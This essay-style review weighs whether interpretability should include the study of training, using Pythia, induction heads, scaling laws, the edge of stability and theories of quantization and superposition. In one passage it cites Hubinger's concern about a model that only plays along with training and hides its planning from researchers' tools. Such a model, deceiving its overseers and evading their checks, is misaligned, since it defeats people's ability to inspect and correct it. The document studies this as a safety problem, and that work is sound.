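# Understanding a model and understanding how to train it: where the boundary lies

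## Trained models, training runs and the question of classification

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chooses. A computer sets these numbers during training by running the network on a large body of examples and gradually adjusting the numbers to reduce the network's errors. Someone who wants to understand the result can work out what the parts of the finished network compute, which is the core of the field called interpretability. They can also study the training, looking for regularities in how networks change and improve. Published definitions differ on whether this second kind of work is also interpretability, and the answer affects a dispute about the side effects of AI safety research.

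### One model and its training run

Pythia-410M is a small language model. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000. It is one of sixteen models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues described in *Pythia* (2023) and released so that outsiders could study how such models develop. It has about 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some 300 million of them are in a stack of 24 layers, and most of the others convert tokens into lists of numbers and back again. Modern systems are far larger, with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens of training text, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026).

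Pythia-410M has 384 attention heads, 16 in each layer. At each position in the text, an attention head places weights on the positions up to that point and carries information forward from the ones with high weight. Without attention, the model would have to predict the next token from the current token alone.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. At every position the model gives some probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p over a large sample of text. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) measured a loss of 1.971 for Pythia-410M on text that the model's developers had held back from training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token.

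Training starts from random parameter values. At each step the computer takes a batch of text and calculates the loss on it and the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. The simplest rule, gradient descent, subtracts η times its gradient from each parameter, where η is a number called the step size or learning rate. Pythia's developers used Adam, a more elaborate rule that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to calculate the change in that parameter.

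Too large a step size does harm, and *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) works through a simple case in which the limit is exact. In this case, the loss is a parabola in one parameter with second derivative a, so a larger a means a sharper curve. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηa). If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold is a curvature of 200.

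Each batch in the Pythia runs held 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and each run lasted 143,000 steps, for a total of about 300 billion tokens. Compute is the total arithmetic a run takes, and Dey and colleagues put it at 1.1 × 10²¹ operations for Pythia-410M.

Such a run mainly produces a sequence of checkpoints, which are saved copies of all the parameters at particular steps. Biderman and colleagues published 154 for each model: one from before the first step, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one for every thousand steps. The "final model" is the last checkpoint. The run also produces a loss curve, which plots the loss against steps or tokens.

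*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) points out that most developers publish only the final checkpoint. This is why researchers still use Pythia, a small model from 2023. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models come to convert their internal states into predictions, chose Pythia as its controlled family in October 2026 and set aside several newer suites. Olmo 3, for example, has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, and SmolLM3 has one only every 40,000 steps. So outsiders can examine the internals of many finished models, but they can see how those internals first form in only a few.

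A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a model from a shorter run. Developers normally lower the step size on a schedule that ends with the run, so a checkpoint taken halfway has missed the last part of the schedule. *EvoLM* (2025) compared complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion, and the checkpoints did consistently worse on the tests. Developers therefore cannot judge from one loss curve how good a shorter run would have been, and have to compare the end points of separate runs.

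### Two questions about the same model

A language model given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" tends to continue with "sat on the mat". Researchers can ask which of its internal parts cause this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism made of two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies into each position a record of the token just before it. If a text contains "cat sat" and later "cat" again, the position of "sat" records that "cat" preceded it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, attends to the position of "sat" because its record matches, and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. The researchers identify induction heads with sequences of random tokens repeated once, because a model cannot predict the repeat from what it has learned about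 ordinary English.

Researchers can check such an answer by interfering with the parts it names. Olsson and colleagues disabled heads one after another, more than 50,000 times across 34 models. In small models, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced how much the model gained from earlier text. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched the Pythia models for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out a task. They replaced the signals on every connection outside a candidate circuit with signals from an altered input, and kept the smallest circuit that still gave at least 80% of the full model's performance. The circuits for two of their four tasks included induction heads. In most of the models, these heads appeared soon after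 2 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of the way through.

A different thing to ask about Pythia-410M is how much lower its loss would be with ten times the compute. Nobody has to look inside the model to answer. Dey and colleagues trained a series of models of increasing size, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which they found to be close to the best use of a given amount of compute. They then fitted a curve to the results. For a run of f operations it gives

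loss = (f / 5.984 × 10²²)^−0.0737 + 0.5066

The formula gives a loss of 1.85 at Pythia-410M's compute budget and 1.64 at ten times that budget. The model's actual loss is 1.97, so the total drop would be about 0.33. A little over a third of this would come from dividing the same compute better between model size and data, because Pythia-410M had more than 700 tokens per parameter, far more than 20. The rest would come from the additional compute.

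Decent evidence supports both parts of the answer. A Cerebras-GPT model with 2.7 billion parameters used the same compute as Pythia-410M, on far less text, and reached a loss of 1.834. The two families also differ in design and vocabulary, so how compute was divided between parameters and text may not explain the entire gap in loss. But the Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so tokens per parameter fall as the models grow. Their losses approach the curve as this happens, and the largest model's loss is only 0.3% above it. Dey and colleagues also extrapolated from smaller models to predict the loss of their 13-billion-parameter model, and came within 0.5%.

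A lower loss usually matters because of the capabilities that come with it, which are the things a model can do, such as answering questions or writing programs. Researchers estimate capabilities with tests. On seven tests of common-sense reasoning, Pythia-410M averaged 41.9%, and the Cerebras-GPT model with equal compute averaged 46.2%.

The words "its loss" in the second question are imprecise, because the best use of ten times the compute would be a different network, with roughly nine billion parameters and no attention heads in common with Pythia-410M. The answer is about a way of making models, and it would still hold if Pythia-410M no longer existed. An account of Pythia-410M's induction heads is about that particular network, and further work has to establish whether it applies to others.

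The two questions do not exhaust the field, however. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast asking why a model gave a certain output with asking why it developed the behaviour in the first place, and they think a science of AI needs the latter. That is a question about training which has internal parts in its answer. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, supply a good example. They found that the number of steps before induction heads begin to form is close to

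e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the length of a passage in tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. With Pythia's settings the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. (Tigges and colleagues' figure is later, probably in part because Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise.) The formula has the form of a scaling law and needs only the settings of the run, yet what it predicts is the appearance of a particular internal component.

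### Four test cases and what depends on their classification

Four findings make good test cases for any proposed boundary between understanding a model and understanding how to train it:

- The compute-optimal scaling law is a fitted rule that gives the lowest loss a fixed amount of compute can buy, together with the division between model size and data that achieves it.
- An ordinary loss curve is the record of one run's loss over time, which anybody who trains a model will have.
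- The sudden formation of induction heads is an event early in training in which these heads appear within a short stretch of steps, the model's use of earlier text improves sharply, and the loss curve shows a bump.
- The edge of stability is a regularity in gradient descent, in which the sharpest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly instead of blowing up as the parabola would suggest.

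These findings differ in how much they describe the inside of the network. Neither the scaling law nor the loss curve describes any of it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite work in which a smooth overall loss curve hid abrupt gains in particular skills, which became visible only when the researchers separated the loss by type of example. The edge of stability concerns all the parameters together and doesn't identify any component with its own function. Cohen and colleagues established it for gradient descent that uses the entire dataset at every step, which practitioners almost never do, and in 2026 *The Origin of Edge of Stability* was still proposing an explanation of the threshold. The induction-head finding identifies both a component and when it forms during training. Olsson and colleagues called its formation a potential bridge between interpretability and the study of scaling laws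 and learning dynamics.

Researchers' purposes overlap, so they are a poor basis for sorting the findings. Olsson and colleagues present their work as a possible route to solving safety problems. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training, and they count scaling laws and the edge of stability among its early results. They give safety as one reason, arguing that such a theory would help people describe and regulate powerful systems and would support the study of models' internal parts. They also give practical reasons, including faster training and better performance for the same compute.

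Some people say that research done to understand AI for safety's sake also makes AI more capable. Whether the evidence supports them depends partly on which findings count as such research. Companies already use scaling laws to plan their training runs, which is relevant evidence if the compute-optimal law counts. If only findings about a model's internal parts count, the evidence has to come from how people have used discoveries like the induction head.

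## Where definitions and field surveys draw the line

The question of whether interpretability includes training predates language models like Pythia. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers were calling models interpretable without defining the word, and set out several things it could mean. One is transparency, or understanding how a model works, which he divides into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could step through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning algorithm that produced it.

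Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians know how the model's error varies with its weights, and they can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. By contrast, Lipton wrote that nobody understood how the training procedures for deep networks worked or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

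The edge of stability is relevant to the first of these complaints because it is a regularity in how gradient descent behaves. A scaling law is relevant to the second but provides less than Lipton asked for. It forecasts the loss from past runs without proving the forecast or explaining why the loss falls as it does. In his scheme, a good theory of the edge of stability would make deep learning more transparent, while a scaling law would at most be something for such a theory to explain.

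Later writers who used the three levels differ on whether the third, algorithmic transparency, includes training. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) includes it, calling a model algorithmically transparent if people can investigate its training mathematically. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), the term means understanding the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Its example is a classifier that finds the most similar stored case and gives the same answer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) explicitly follows Lipton's framework but also uses the term for an open path from input to output. Three works are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that readers should check what a writer means by "algorithmic transparency" before concluding that it includes training.

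In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger separates inspection transparency, which comes from examining a trained model, from training process transparency, which is an understanding of when and why a model's features emerge during training. He arranges the field's problems in eight levels, with understanding individual components of a finished model first and understanding training second. He argues that the second level depends on the first because explaining how a model changed requires understanding it at one or more points in training.

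Hubinger includes training for a practical reason. He worries about a model that behaves well only because it is playing along with the training process, and he suspects such a model could learn to think in ways researchers' tools would miss. Catching it may require understanding training well enough to see the model planning to evade them.

Hubinger's two examples of progress on training process transparency do not fit his definition equally well. One is the bump in the loss curve that marks the formation of induction heads. The other is *Deep Double Descent*, a study showing that a model's error on new data can fall, rise and fall again as the model grows or trains for longer. Researchers can establish this without understanding any component of any model, so it lacks the dependency he describes. If double descent counts, it is hard to see why a scaling law should not, since both describe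 how error varies with model size and length of training.

### A separate science of training

Simon and colleagues call much of the research on training "learning mechanics." It deals with the dynamics of training, mostly describes coarse aggregate statistics, and aims at quantitative predictions that experiments could refute. They compare its simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability, to Kepler's laws and Ohm's law. They want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning. Mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a trained model's internal parts, would be its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals would be its psychology.

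They base the division on how well each subject can be described mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it. An account of the parts of a network that make this distinction is therefore likely to be largely qualitative. Loss and curvature are single numbers, and some of these numbers follow simple equations, but a theory of them would be too low-level to explain what the parts of a network mean.

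Learning mechanics also covers some of what happens inside a network. Simon and colleagues include in it a finding called neural collapse, which concerns networks that sort inputs into classes. At the end of training, inputs of the same class produce activity in the last hidden layer that clusters tightly around an average, and the averages for the different classes are equally far from one another. Like a scaling law, this finding describes an aggregate, in this case the activity across all the inputs, and doesn't identify what any individual neuron does.

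Research on how particular internal parts of a model form falls between interpretability and learning mechanics. Simon and colleagues treat the work on how induction heads form as an example of interpretability researchers taking an interest in dynamics, and they encourage more of it. They say that developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internal structure forms during training, grew out of the mechanistic interpretability community but pursues the same goal as learning mechanics.

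Biderman and colleagues think most interpretability research mistakenly studies a finished model instead of the process that made it. A typical circuit study examines one model, often at one checkpoint, and doesn't show whether the circuit exists in a larger model or in one trained from a different random initialization.

The best example from Biderman and colleagues is the history of selective neurons, which become active for only one of the classes that a network has learned to recognise. Researchers once hoped to understand networks through these neurons because each seemed to have a clear meaning. In 2021 Leavitt and Morcos found that the neurons harmed performance, and in 2023 Ranadive and colleagues explained why by showing that they were left over from an early stage of training. Someone with access only to the finished network could have correctly described what each neuron responded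 to and still been wrong about its importance.

This is a good argument for including training in interpretability, since knowing how an internal part developed changed what people could conclude about it. It is a much weaker argument for including scaling laws. Biderman and colleagues admire scaling laws as a notable exception in a field that rarely predicts anything about a model before training it, and they want similar predictions for memorization, social bias and behaviour that matters for safety. But they warn that a researcher can predict well by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives the result. They rank prediction below two harder abilities: redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a run that reliably gives a model the properties its developers chose in advance. They see all three as signs of progress towards a theory, but a researcher could have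 any of them without the theory.

### How recent surveys treat training

Surveys offer a different kind of evidence because they have to decide what to cover. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define their subject as work on the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization, meaning how a model solves a whole class of problems rather than why it made one particular decision. They discuss training mainly as an application. Knowledge of a model's mechanisms might help developers predict when new capabilities will appear, choose better training data, or monitor a run by connecting drops in the loss to gains in ability.

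Sharkey and colleagues also describe a long-term hope, which they credit to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, of connecting small structures inside a model to large-scale facts about training, such as how the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the parameters) changes as models grow. They write that this will require describing how a network's mechanisms change throughout learning. Interpretability would then include studying how a model's internal parts form, and might one day help explain scaling behaviour. They add that the field still needs a more thoughtful definition of interpretability than anyone has given.

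*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, sets two conditions for a mechanistic analysis. It must engage with a model's internals and support causal claims through interventions, such as disabling a component and observing the effect. The review observes that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. Still, it covers learning dynamics in depth, and two of the six research programmes it distinguishes are about training. Developmental interpretability aims to explain how a model's internal structure and capabilities form. The other programme, "Interpretability Across Time", aims to predict what a model will become and to intervene before it turns out badly. It builds on three areas of research, the first of which is the study of scaling laws.

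Barez and colleagues mention scaling laws because success at predicting loss has encouraged attempts to predict properties that matter for safety. That is not enough to conclude that they classify scaling laws as interpretability. They also give a section to training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, while stating that it fails their two conditions. They include it because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic methods. Inclusion in a survey is therefore weak evidence of how the surveyors classify a topic, and the conditions they state are better evidence.

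Researchers classify learning mechanics differently, which shows how unsettled the line is. Barez and colleagues cite the paper that named learning mechanics as an example of safety-driven mechanistic interpretability, within the approach that studies the path of learning rather than a fixed checkpoint. Simon and colleagues had described the same work as separate from interpretability but related to it, as physics is to biology.

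These documents also share authors. Stella Biderman helped write the position paper and both surveys, Barez worked on the position paper and the later survey, and Eric Michaud co-wrote the learning mechanics paper and the earlier survey. All four documents place the formation of internal parts in interpretability, or at least on its border, but their agreement counts for less than it would if they came from four separate groups.

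*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the widest definition of interpretability. Responding to people who think the field has contributed little to progress in AI, Potts argues that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts that analysis as interpretability even when it is informal and relies on intuition and trial and error. He does not discuss scaling laws, but his definition gives no obvious reason to exclude them, since a systematic study of how loss depends on model size and data is an analysis of how networks learn.

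Potts does not apply this definition consistently. When he turns to safety, he discusses how OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025. According to Potts, free-form analysis found the causes, and the company then improved the later stages of training and the system prompt. He doesn't count this as a success for interpretability because, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or traced the behavior to particular weights. But free-form analysis would have been enough by the standard he applied to innovations. Perhaps he means only the newest methods when he discusses safety, but then his two arguments are about different fields.

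### Four criteria and the test cases

These writers rely on four criteria, usually without separating them. Hubinger, like Biderman and colleagues, distinguishes findings by whether they concern a finished model or the process that made it. Simon and colleagues mainly use the level of detail, separating findings about particular parts of a network from findings about a quantity that sums over all of them. Barez and colleagues classify by method, asking whether researchers worked on the internals and intervened there. Some arguments depend on the researcher's purpose. Lipton, for instance, thought that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about, such as fairness.

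The table applies a strict version of each criterion to the compute-optimal scaling law, an ordinary loss curve, the formation of induction heads and the edge of stability.

| Finding | Object: a finished model? | Detail: particular internal parts? | Method: work on the internals? | Purpose: something beyond a better score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal scaling law | No. It is about a way of making models. | No. It gives the loss and the best division of compute. | No. Researchers fit a curve to the results of many runs. | Mostly no. Developers use it to plan runs, though it also inspires forecasts for safety. |
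| Ordinary loss curve | No. It is about one run. | No. It gives the loss. | No. The computer records the loss as the run proceeds. | Depends on who is reading it. |
| Formation of induction heads | No. It is an event during training. | Yes. It is about a type of attention head. | Yes. Researchers measure the heads at checkpoints, disable them and alter the architecture in which they form. | Yes. The discoverers hoped to help solve safety problems. |
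| Edge of stability | No. It is about the path that training takes. | No. It is about one curvature for all the parameters. | Partly. Researchers calculate the curvature from the parameters, but intervene on the step size. | Mostly yes. The aim is to understand why gradient descent works. |

Read strictly, the criterion of object excludes all four findings, including the one that meets every other criterion. Induction heads themselves would pass, because anyone can look for them in a finished model, but the account of how they form fails. This seems a poor result for a criterion of interpretability, since evidence about how the heads form and what they do often comes from the same experiments.

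Classifying research by method and classifying it by level of detail give different results for the edge of stability. Researchers can't detect it from a model's answers, because the calculation requires the parameters and the way the loss depends on them. Barez and colleagues count work on any learned parameters as engagement with internals, so their first condition, taken literally, includes the edge of stability. The experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce also provide causal evidence, since changing the step size changed the level at which the curvature settled, as the 2/η rule predicts. But that intervention changes the settings of the run, whereas the interventions that Barez and colleagues list, such as disabling a component or replacing its signal with one from another input, act on the model itself.

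Classifying work by its purpose gives the least stable answers, because the purpose can change while the finding stays the same. Engineers routinely log a loss curve to watch for faults, but Olsson and colleagues treated the bump in one as evidence. Scaling laws have the same problem. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues of rare harmful answers, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities of such an answer in a small sample of queries grew predictably with the number of queries, and the researchers could extrapolate the risk across up to three orders of magnitude. Their result has the form of a scaling law, serves safety and doesn't require looking inside the model. Judged by purpose, it would count as interpretability, but a curve of the same form that a developer fitted to plan a larger model would not.

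### The narrow, developmental and broad definitions

Object and level of detail give three usable definitions. The narrow definition limits interpretability to findings about particular internal parts of a finished model. None of the four test cases qualifies, although an account of what the induction heads do in the final Pythia-410M would. Hubinger's inspection transparency comes close to this definition, but neither he nor the surveys propose it as the limit of the field. The main support for the narrow definition is that, according to both Biderman and colleagues and Barez and colleagues, it describes what most interpretability researchers do.

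Under the developmental definition, interpretability must still be about a model's internal parts, but the model need not be finished, so the field also covers how those parts form during training. Of the four cases, only the formation of induction heads qualifies. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when those heads begin to form also qualifies, because it predicts when a component will appear. Sharkey and colleagues come close to this definition when they ask for descriptions of how mechanisms change. Hubinger's wording for training process transparency matches it, though double descent does not fit the definition.

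The broad definition has neither requirement, so interpretability covers any analysis of how networks learn and behave. Scaling laws such as the compute-optimal law qualify, as do the edge of stability and the formation of induction heads. An ordinary loss curve becomes part of an analysis only when somebody draws a conclusion from it. Potts is the clearest advocate of this definition. Lipton partly agrees, because algorithmic transparency would include a theory of how gradient descent behaves.

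The selective neurons are a strong reason to prefer the developmental definition to the narrow one. Researchers misjudged an internal part because they did not know its history, so a field that aims to understand such parts should study their history too. The case for the broad definition is weaker. Most empirical research on machine learning analyses how networks learn or behave, so little of it would fall outside that definition. The broad definition does match what people often mean by "understanding AI" in ordinary speech, which matters for the claim that such understanding speeds up capabilities.

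Neural collapse is one borderline case. It concerns the internals of a finished network, so it could fit the narrow definition if a whole layer counts as a part, but Simon and colleagues assign it to learning mechanics. The three definitions don't mention method, but the level of detail usually determines it, because researchers who want to know what a part does have to examine that part.

### Boundary-work

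People who define a field may also be thinking about who gets its credit and money. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe science to set it apart from other activities. He argued that they do this partly to gain authority and resources, exclude rivals and protect their independence.

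Gieryn's best-known example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on which rival he compared it with. He stressed its practical usefulness and basis in observation when the rival was religion, but turned to theory and the value of knowledge for its own sake when the rival was the work of engineers and mechanics, who were at least as useful. Gieryn's account does not imply that Tyndall was dishonest, because science has both sides and a speaker can choose which to present. Gieryn was writing about the border between science and everything else, so applying his idea to a border between research specialities extends it.

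Much of the evidence that something similar happens in interpretability comes from *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), which identifies four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrower technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broader one covers any research that describes a network's internals. The other two uses are cultural. Some people apply the term only to work from one particular community, and others apply it to all interpretability research. When the term refers to one community's work, it indicates who wrote a paper but not which methods they used.

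Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this by the history of two communities. Researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of the internals of language models by 2016. Olah later coined the new term for research on image models, first published in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a model's output. His group turned to language models in 2021. A community with roots in AI safety formed around this work without engaging the existing researchers, and it often reinvented their methods. They argue that financial and social incentives now encourage members of the older community to adopt the newer one's label.

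This only partly supports Gieryn's idea. Money and standing apparently do affect who uses the word. But Olah had a technical reason for drawing the original line, at a time when researchers were losing confidence in saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves blame the later confusion on a historical accident, which is a different explanation from a bid for resources. They are parties to the dispute, since both had published in the older community.

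Some sceptics hold that interpretability is merely analysis and that any improvement to a model based on it falls outside the field. Potts answers that they define the field too narrowly, and he says openly that this can affect its reputation and funding. He also hopes to recruit more of his colleagues. These concerns give him a reason to favour the broad definition, which lets interpretability share the credit for every major innovation in AI, and his definition does shift between arguments, as Tyndall's did. But the shift does not always help his case. Under the broad definition he could have claimed the repair of GPT-4o for interpretability, yet he says he has no success story in safety to point to.

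Funding does not always depend on the label either. Saphra is also an author of the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, which criticises mainstream interpretability and argues for the study of training. Coefficient Giving supports her with a grant for technical AI safety research, according to the paper's acknowledgements. One grant is weak evidence, particularly as she also works on interpretability, but it shows a safety funder supporting a researcher who argues publicly for work on training dynamics.

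Boundary-work thus plausibly explains why some researchers adopt the word "mechanistic" and why Potts resists a narrow definition. It doesn't help in choosing between the definitions, because people who stand to gain from a definition may still have good reasons for it. For example, whether the selective neurons are leftovers from early training doesn't depend on which field is funded to study them.

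## Theories that derive scaling laws from what a model learns

Dey and colleagues fitted their scaling law without looking inside any model, but what happens inside could still cause it. Boyle's law described gases long before physicists explained it by the motion of molecules. Some theorists think scaling laws likewise result from what happens among a network's parts, while others derive the same kind of curve from the training data alone.

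These theories are all meant to explain a power law. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however good the model is. The loss in excess of that minimum is roughly proportional to N^−α, where N is the number of parameters and the exponent α measures how fast the excess falls as N grows. Making a model ten times larger therefore divides the excess by 10^α. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained for its 2022 study of compute-optimal scaling, a later reanalysis estimated α at about 0.35, so a tenfold increase in size removes a little more than half of the excess.

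### Skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that what a model learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. They make three assumptions:

- A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
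- Models acquire quanta in order of usefulness, so a larger model has everything a smaller one has, and more.
- The use of quanta follows a power law. The kth most used quantum matters for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that the loss is a if the model has it and b if it doesn't. A model with the n most used quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of predictions that depend on quanta it lacks. That share is proportional to the sum of 1/k^(α+1) over every k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss in excess of a is too.

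Model size and data can each limit n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, D training examples are enough for a number of quanta proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), because rarer quanta need larger datasets. This gives two scaling laws:

loss − a ∝ N^(−α), when model size is the limit

loss − a ∝ D^(−α/(α+1)), when data is the limit

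For example, suppose α is 1, so that use falls as 1/k². The most used quantum then matters for 61% of predictions, the next for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. Suppose also that the loss is 5 on a prediction whose quantum the model lacks and 1 on the others. A model with the top ten quanta lacks the quantum for 5.8% of predictions, so its loss is 1 + 4 × 0.058, or 1.23. With the top hundred, the share is 0.6% and the loss is 1.024, so the excess over 1 has fallen almost tenfold. If each quantum takes 1,000 parameters, the model has to grow tenfold for this improvement, from 10,000 parameters to 100,000. If learning a quantum also takes 100 examples that use it, the dataset has to grow a hundredfold, from about 16,000 examples to 1.6 million.

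Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with this structure built in. The task had 500 puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned the puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. So the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the exponents did not match the theory's predictions. For the fall in loss with training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured exponent was about 0.45, because a puzzle ten times rarer took only about six and a half times as long to learn.

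The evidence from language models is weaker. Across the six smallest of the seven Pythia models tested, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. Given that exponent, the theory predicts that the k-th most used quantum is used in text with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.083. To look for quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient of the loss on each. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that predictions from the same module would depend on the same parameters. One group consisted of continuations of number sequences. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, rather than the predicted 1.08.

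They put the uncertainty of this measurement at 0.2 or more. It may be larger, since the method gave about 1.1 on the puzzles, where the true exponent was 1.4. The expected value is also uncertain, because the figure of 0.083 treats the whole loss as a power law, whereas the theory is about the loss above a floor. Fits that include a floor give larger exponents, such as Chinchilla's 0.35. An exponent that large would imply 1.35 for the quanta, and the measured 1.24 is compatible with that as well.

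The relation between the two scaling laws is easier to check. In the quantization model, a parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.35/1.35, or about 0.26. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports that the original Chinchilla study found a data exponent of 0.28 and a replication found 0.37. The first is close to the predicted value, but the second is larger than the parameter exponent, which the model does not allow. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents across many earlier studies and judged the results too messy to decide whether the relation holds.

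They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. On most tokens, the loss improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They can explain this if predicting those tokens draws on many quanta, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skills from the structure of the data, and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. Experiments that split a loss curve by skill test whether learning is discrete more directly than measuring a scaling exponent can.

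The derivation also doesn't require a network to have a separate module for each skill. The algebra would be the same if "quantum" meant "type of question the model gets right", so even a perfect match between predicted and measured exponents wouldn't show whether such modules exist. Evidence for them has to come from inside the network, and so far the theory's main evidence of this kind is the grouping of gradients.

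### Features that share dimensions

A different theory starts from how models store information. At each position in a text, Pythia-410M keeps 1,024 numbers, which define a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. Many interpretability researchers think that models represent a feature, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in this space. At most 1,024 directions can be at right angles to one another, yet the vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens. A model can leave most features out, or it can let their directions overlap, so that reading one feature picks up interference from others. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

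*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied the consequences in a toy model adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. Its input is a long list of features, each present with some probability and at a random strength. The model multiplies the list by a matrix to compress it into m numbers, where m is the model's width, and then uses the same matrix to reconstruct the list. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The model has no attention and does not predict the next token, so its errors come only from storage.

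The researchers controlled superposition through weight decay, a term in the optimizer that shrinks parameters at each step. With ordinary weight decay, the model stored the most frequent features cleanly and dropped the others. Its loss depended on the total frequency of the dropped features, the same kind of sum as in the quantization model. The loss therefore followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

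When weight decay was reversed to push every feature's vector towards a length of 1, the model stored nearly all the features with some overlap. The loss was proportional to 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. The exponent rose above 1 only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

Geometry explains most of this. When many vectors of length 1 share a space with far fewer dimensions, m, some pair must have a squared overlap of at least about 1/m. For 50,000 vectors, this minimum is 0.00096 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.00047 in 2,048, where 1 would mean that two vectors lie along the same line. The toy model's most strongly represented features came close to this limit. Interference adds to the loss in proportion to the squared overlap, so doubling the model's width, m, halves the loss.

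Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output matrix, which converts a model's final internal state into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between the tokens' vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla. Both are close to the theory's prediction of 1, but each is below it by about twice its stated uncertainty.

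This agreement is stronger evidence than the quantization model's, because the theory fixes the exponent at 1. It still doesn't show that superposition causes the scaling, since developers usually make models deeper as they make them wider, and some of the improvement attributed to width may come from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole.

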